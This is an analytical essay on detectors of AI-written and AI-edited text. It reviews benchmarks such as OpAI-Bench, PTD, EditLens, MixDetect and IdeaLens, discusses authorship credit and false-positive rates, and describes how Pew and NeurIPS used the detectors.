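In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as AI edits build up in a human text. Their benchmark, OpAI-Bench, starts from 15,722 student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. A language model edits each document in eight steps. Each step re-edits the sentences from earlier steps and adds new ones, until the model has edited every sentence.

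They gave the texts to general-purpose models and asked which sentences were AI-generated. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged only about 1% of the sentences in unedited essays. Its recall on the edited ones did not rise steadily:

| Share of sentences edited | Latest edit | Gemini 3 Flash's recall on essays |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Paraphrase | 38% |
| 40% | Change style | 62% |
| 50% | Shorten | 41% |
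| 60% | Expand | 61% |
| 75% | Change style | 72% |
| 90% | Paraphrase | 49% |
| 100% | Polish | 43% |

Of the four kinds of writing, the detector did best on essays. When 40% of the sentences were edited, its recall was 36% on abstracts, 27% on news and 16% on government reports.

Both the kind of edit and the number of edited sentences change from row to row, so Bsharat and colleagues ran further tests in which they varied only one of them. When they held the share of edited sentences constant, shortened sentences were generally the hardest for the general-purpose models to find and expanded ones the easiest. This is plausible because a shortened sentence may contain few words that the paraphrasing model added.

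The first step, in which a model polishes 15% of the sentences, was harder still. GPT-5.4 missed 98% of the polished sentences in essays, but its overall accuracy was 83% because most sentences were untouched and it rarely flagged anything. The study asked the models to label each sentence "human-written" or "AI-generated", and "human-written" is a reasonable label for a person's sentence with a few corrections, so some of the misses reflect disagreement about what the label should mean.

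Specialised detectors that had no training on OpAI-Bench tended to flag either too little or too much. SeqXGPT, the sentence-level detector from 2023, missed nearly all the edited sentences. GenAI-Sentence found many more of them, but it flagged 48% to 79% of the sentences in unedited documents, depending on the kind of writing. GigaCheck rarely flagged human text, but when 40% of the sentences were edited, it missed 71% of the AI-edited text in essays and 95% in news. Detectors the researchers trained on the benchmark were generally steadier, although their results still varied with the kind of writing and the model that made the edits.

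When the share of edited sentences rose from 75% to 100%, leaving no untouched text, recall on essays fell from 72% to 43% for Gemini and from 59% to 38% for GPT-5.4. Losing the contrast with human sentences could explain the drop, but so could the change from rewriting the style to polishing. On scientific abstracts, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell only from 74% to 72%.

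## What does a flagged sentence show about who wrote a text?

A reader who sees a flagged sentence might conclude that an AI paraphrased it, that an AI wrote it, or that the idea in it isn't the author's. Li and colleagues trained their detector only for the first of these claims. The claims can come apart:

| How the sentence came about | Correct PTD label | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
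| A student wrote it and ChatGPT reworded it | Paraphrased | The student |
| ChatGPT wrote it from a one-line prompt | Original | ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT wrote it and another model reworded it | Paraphrased | ChatGPT |
| A student wrote it from ChatGPT's outline | Original | ChatGPT |

If the detector works as intended, it flags nothing in an essay that ChatGPT wrote from start to finish. When Li and colleagues use the detector as a filter, they go beyond identifying paraphrased sentences and treat heavily paraphrased texts as machine-generated.

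### Could a person have made the change?

PASTED contains no paraphrases written by people, so Li and colleagues' results don't show whether the detector would flag a sentence that its author reworked in a second draft.

*MixDetect*, the word-by-word detector from September 2026, did undergo such a test. Its developers took argumentative texts that people had written and then revised, and had an AI edit the same texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean score for AI editing was 0.01087 for the original drafts, 0.01089 for the human revisions and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. In all 86 sets of drafts, the AI version scored higher than both human versions.

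So a detector can respond to AI editing without responding to every revision. But this detector was trained on different data from PTD, and ordinary redrafting may change a passage much less than deliberate paraphrasing does. A fairer comparison for PTD would use human and AI paraphrases of the same spans, with about the same amount of rewording.

People who often use words that AI editors favor may also be at slightly more risk of a false flag. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" is 21 times as common.

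Another *MixDetect* test used AI texts that professional writers had improved. The score fell by 0.309 in the passages they edited, but also by 0.106 in passages they left alone. PTD scores depend on context too, so changing one sentence could add or remove a flag on the sentence next to it.

### What a flag adds to a plagiarism case

Sentence scores could make plagiarism decisions fairer, as Li and colleagues suggest. A teacher could ask about the flagged sentences and look for them in earlier drafts without treating the rest of the essay as suspect. An estimate of the degree of paraphrasing could also help where a school allows light polishing but not rewriting.

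Plagiarism depends on where the original came from, and a PTD detector doesn't identify the original. If one student asks ChatGPT to reword a sentence from their own draft and another asks it to reword one from a published article, both sentences can get the same score. Paraphrasing can hide copied text from software that looks for matching words, so a flag may still be a useful reason to search for a source, but the evidence of plagiarism would be the source.

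### Who gets credit for a reworded sentence?

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to divide a paraphrased text between a human and an AI author. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide it word by word in *HACo-Det*. They had four language models paraphrase passages in 11,200 human texts, usually over several rounds. They attribute each word in a paraphrased passage to the machine unless the same word, in the same tense, appears in the original passage, in which case it keeps its earlier author.

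By this rule, if an AI turns "I lost my keys yesterday" into "Yesterday my keys went missing", the person gets credit for "yesterday", "my" and "keys", and the AI for "went" and "missing". If the AI writes "Yesterday I lost my keys" instead, the person gets credit for every word.

At the sentence level, though, the dataset labels every paraphrased sentence as machine-generated. Su and colleagues convert a detector's word labels into a sentence label by majority vote. A detector that labelled every word correctly in these two examples would therefore get both sentences wrong.

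The word rule also credits people with words that match only by coincidence. Words such as "the" and "of" occur in most passages, so they count as human even when the model has rewritten everything around them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is one of many possible ones and that the point at which authorship changes can be subjective.

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) reject this kind of division for edited text. Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors, and the conference ICLR published the paper in 2026. Thai and colleagues accept that a text can have separable authors, as when a person writes one paragraph and an AI writes the next. But when an AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence. Even if the AI replaces every word with a synonym, the ideas are still the person's. Thai and colleagues therefore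 call sentence-level tasks "ill-posed" for this kind of writing, meaning that they have no correct answer.

Their detector, also called EditLens, scores a whole text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). To train it, they had language models edit human texts using varied instructions from a collection of 303, and measured how much each edit changed the text's meaning and wording. The detector learns to estimate the amount of change from the edited text alone. Three people experienced with AI writing also judged which text in each of 100 pairs of edited texts contained more AI editing. Their judgements agreed moderately well with the measured amount of change.

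PTD can be defended well against this objection. The labels in PASTED record which sentences a model replaced, and that record is accurate whoever deserves the credit for the text. A detector can try to locate those edits without assigning an author. Thai and colleagues take a similar position on their own score, saying that their objective is "not to attribute authorship" but to predict how much a text changed.

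The reply works best when an AI has edited a text once, as in PASTED. Suppose a model merges two sentences, the writer cuts half of the result and adds a clause, and a second model polishes the paragraph. There is then no simple yes-or-no answer to whether an AI paraphrased a given sentence, and it isn't clear which earlier version to treat as the original when measuring the degree of paraphrasing.

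A score for the whole text avoids the need for sentence labels but, like the polish ratio, can't separate light editing throughout from a heavy rewrite of one part. *MixDetect* separates them by splitting the overall amount of AI editing *S* into two parts:

*S* = *Q* × *M*,

where *Q* is the share of words that the AI affected and *M* is the average strength of the edits to those words. If an AI lightly edits 80% of the words, with an average strength of 0.25, *S* is 0.2. If it affects only 25% of the words but with a strength of 0.8, *S* is also 0.2.

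To estimate both parts, *MixDetect* predicts whether an AI edited each word and, if so, how much. It is better at the first task. Its estimates of *Q* correlated at 0.88 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for *M*. For individual replaced words, the correlation between estimated and actual strength was only 0.38, so a strong colour on a single word is weak evidence of heavy editing.

None of these numbers measures who deserves credit for a text. When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on edits by the writing assistant Grammarly, "Summarize this" was among the instructions that led to the highest scores, although a faithful summary contains only the author's ideas. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, argue that the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process, which detector scores don't directly reveal.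 They suggest, for example, that one could credit a person with the content and an AI with the structure when the AI reorganises the person's draft, but a single score can't express that division.

### Which detector first measured the degree of editing?

In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced the polish ratio, a continuous score for the extent of AI editing in a text. Li and colleagues' regression models gave continuous scores to sentences in 2024. Thai and colleagues' claim that EditLens is the first AI detector to estimate the extent of AI editing as a continuous score is therefore wrong as worded. *EditLens* cites neither earlier paper.

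EditLens covers far more kinds of editing than the study by Yang and colleagues, which used one main instruction and only scientific abstracts, or PASTED, which contains only paraphrases. When an AI edited human texts, the mean EditLens score rose by 0.38, but when it edited AI-written texts, the mean fell by 0.05. The score therefore reflects how much of the text seems to come from AI, while a PTD detector should flag an AI's rewording of AI text just as it flags a rewording of human text.

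### Whose ideas are they?

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, built a detector to identify where a text's ideas came from, which neither EditLens nor PTD is designed to do. A language model first removes most of the wording by reducing each document to an outline. Each item in the outline has a role, such as "event account" or "evaluation", and a short description of the content. The detector then classifies the outline.

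The Westlake researchers trained the model on about 842,000 web documents. Nobody knows who came up with the ideas in so many documents, so they used labels from Pangram's detector, which classifies the prose, and assumed that the words and ideas in each document had the same source. They also paraphrased the outlines during training to remove any remaining original wording.

The results show that a paraphrase gives little evidence of where the ideas came from. On one benchmark of human documents that a language model had paraphrased, Pangram 4 flagged 43% and IdeaLens 5%. In another test, models wrote documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged 95% when the person supplied only a topic and 7% when the prompt included the person's full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% with the full outline. When the plans came from AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level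 of detail.

To test the reverse case, 17 computer science graduate students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of what they wrote, and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. Many of the stories that IdeaLens missed had events or details that the writers had added, so "human" may be partly correct for some of them.

IdeaLens detects ideas that resemble those in AI-written documents, such as details that would fit any similar subject and claims that ignore drawbacks or limits. People have generic ideas too, although IdeaLens flagged only one of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT. It also can't show that an idea came from the person who signed the text, because an argument copied from another human author should still count as human. Because it assesses whole documents and works less well on short ones, it is a poor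 tool for deciding where the idea in one flagged sentence came from.

In August 2026, Pangram's detector labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas were AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues point out that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Drafts or chat logs could have helped settle the matter, but Gigot offered none. Even a correct result from IdeaLens would not refute Gigot, because Druckenmiller could sincerely hold an opinion that an AI suggested to him.

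### How often would a flag be wrong?

All of this assumes that the flag is correct. Even at a 1% false positive rate, a text with 20 untouched sentences has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). In a class of 30 students who each hand in such a text, five or six would get a false flag. The expected total is six false flags whether or not errors are independent, but if errors cluster, the flags would fall on fewer students.

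A teacher could ignore texts with only one flag. If errors were independent, this would cut the share of untouched texts that come under suspicion from 18% to 1.7%. The rule would be less effective if errors clustered in the same texts, and it would miss every text in which an AI had paraphrased just one sentence.

The chance that a particular flag is right also depends on how common paraphrasing is. The following table uses the classifier's recall of 47.21% on new texts and shows what would happen with 1,000 sentences:

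| Share of sentences paraphrased | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 118 | 7.5 | 94% |
| 5% | 23.6 | 9.5 | 71% |
| 1% | 4.7 | 9.9 | 32% |

The first row is close to the mix in PASTED, where paraphrasing is common by design. In a class where students rarely use AI to reword text, most flags would be wrong, even though the detector would be no worse.

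The 1% rate may not apply to human writers either. Language models wrote many of the untouched sentences in Li and colleagues' tests, and Li and colleagues report no separate false positive rate for sentences by people. A student who wrote every word could be more or less likely to have a sentence flagged than these figures suggest.

### How people use detectors now

Two prominent uses of AI detection in 2026 relied on Pangram's models rather than PTD. In one, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined a Pew Research Center sample of 490,000 English-language web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date, and those may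 not be typical.

The researchers used an open version of EditLens and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The Pew Research Center says they chose this threshold to bring the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that an AI wrote a fifth of the page. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* starts its "edited" category at 0.16, so a page that scored 0.18 would count as AI-edited there but not in the Pew study.

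About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT also crossed the threshold, and most of those are probably errors. These errors matter little for the overall trend, but more where AI text is rare. On .edu sites, the detector flagged about 0.5% of pages before ChatGPT and 1% in early 2026. If the error rate stayed the same, about half of the .edu pages flagged in 2026 were false alarms. Pew warns against treating the result for any single page as definitive.

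The other use did lead to verdicts on individual texts. The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They screened 969 submissions with Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it flags. It flagged every window in 28% of the submissions. It flagged fewer than half of the windows in each of 159 papers from a comparable conference in 2022, before ChatGPT.

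A large window can contain both human and AI text, so the organisers also tried smaller ones on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 100% of the text with the standard windows, 91% on average with windows of about 100 words, and only 62% with windows of about 50 words, or two to three sentences. The organisers chose 100 words as a compromise.

The organisers then rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the policy. They were concerned partly that readers of an AI-written paper can't tell whether all the ideas are human. Pangram's score doesn't show this, so they asked the authors in the second group for a version history with a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after them, and the final paper. These authors had to show that the AI had added no new substantive content and that people had checked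 its work. The 178 rejected submissions had no standard right of appeal, and the detector's score was enough to reject 77 of them.
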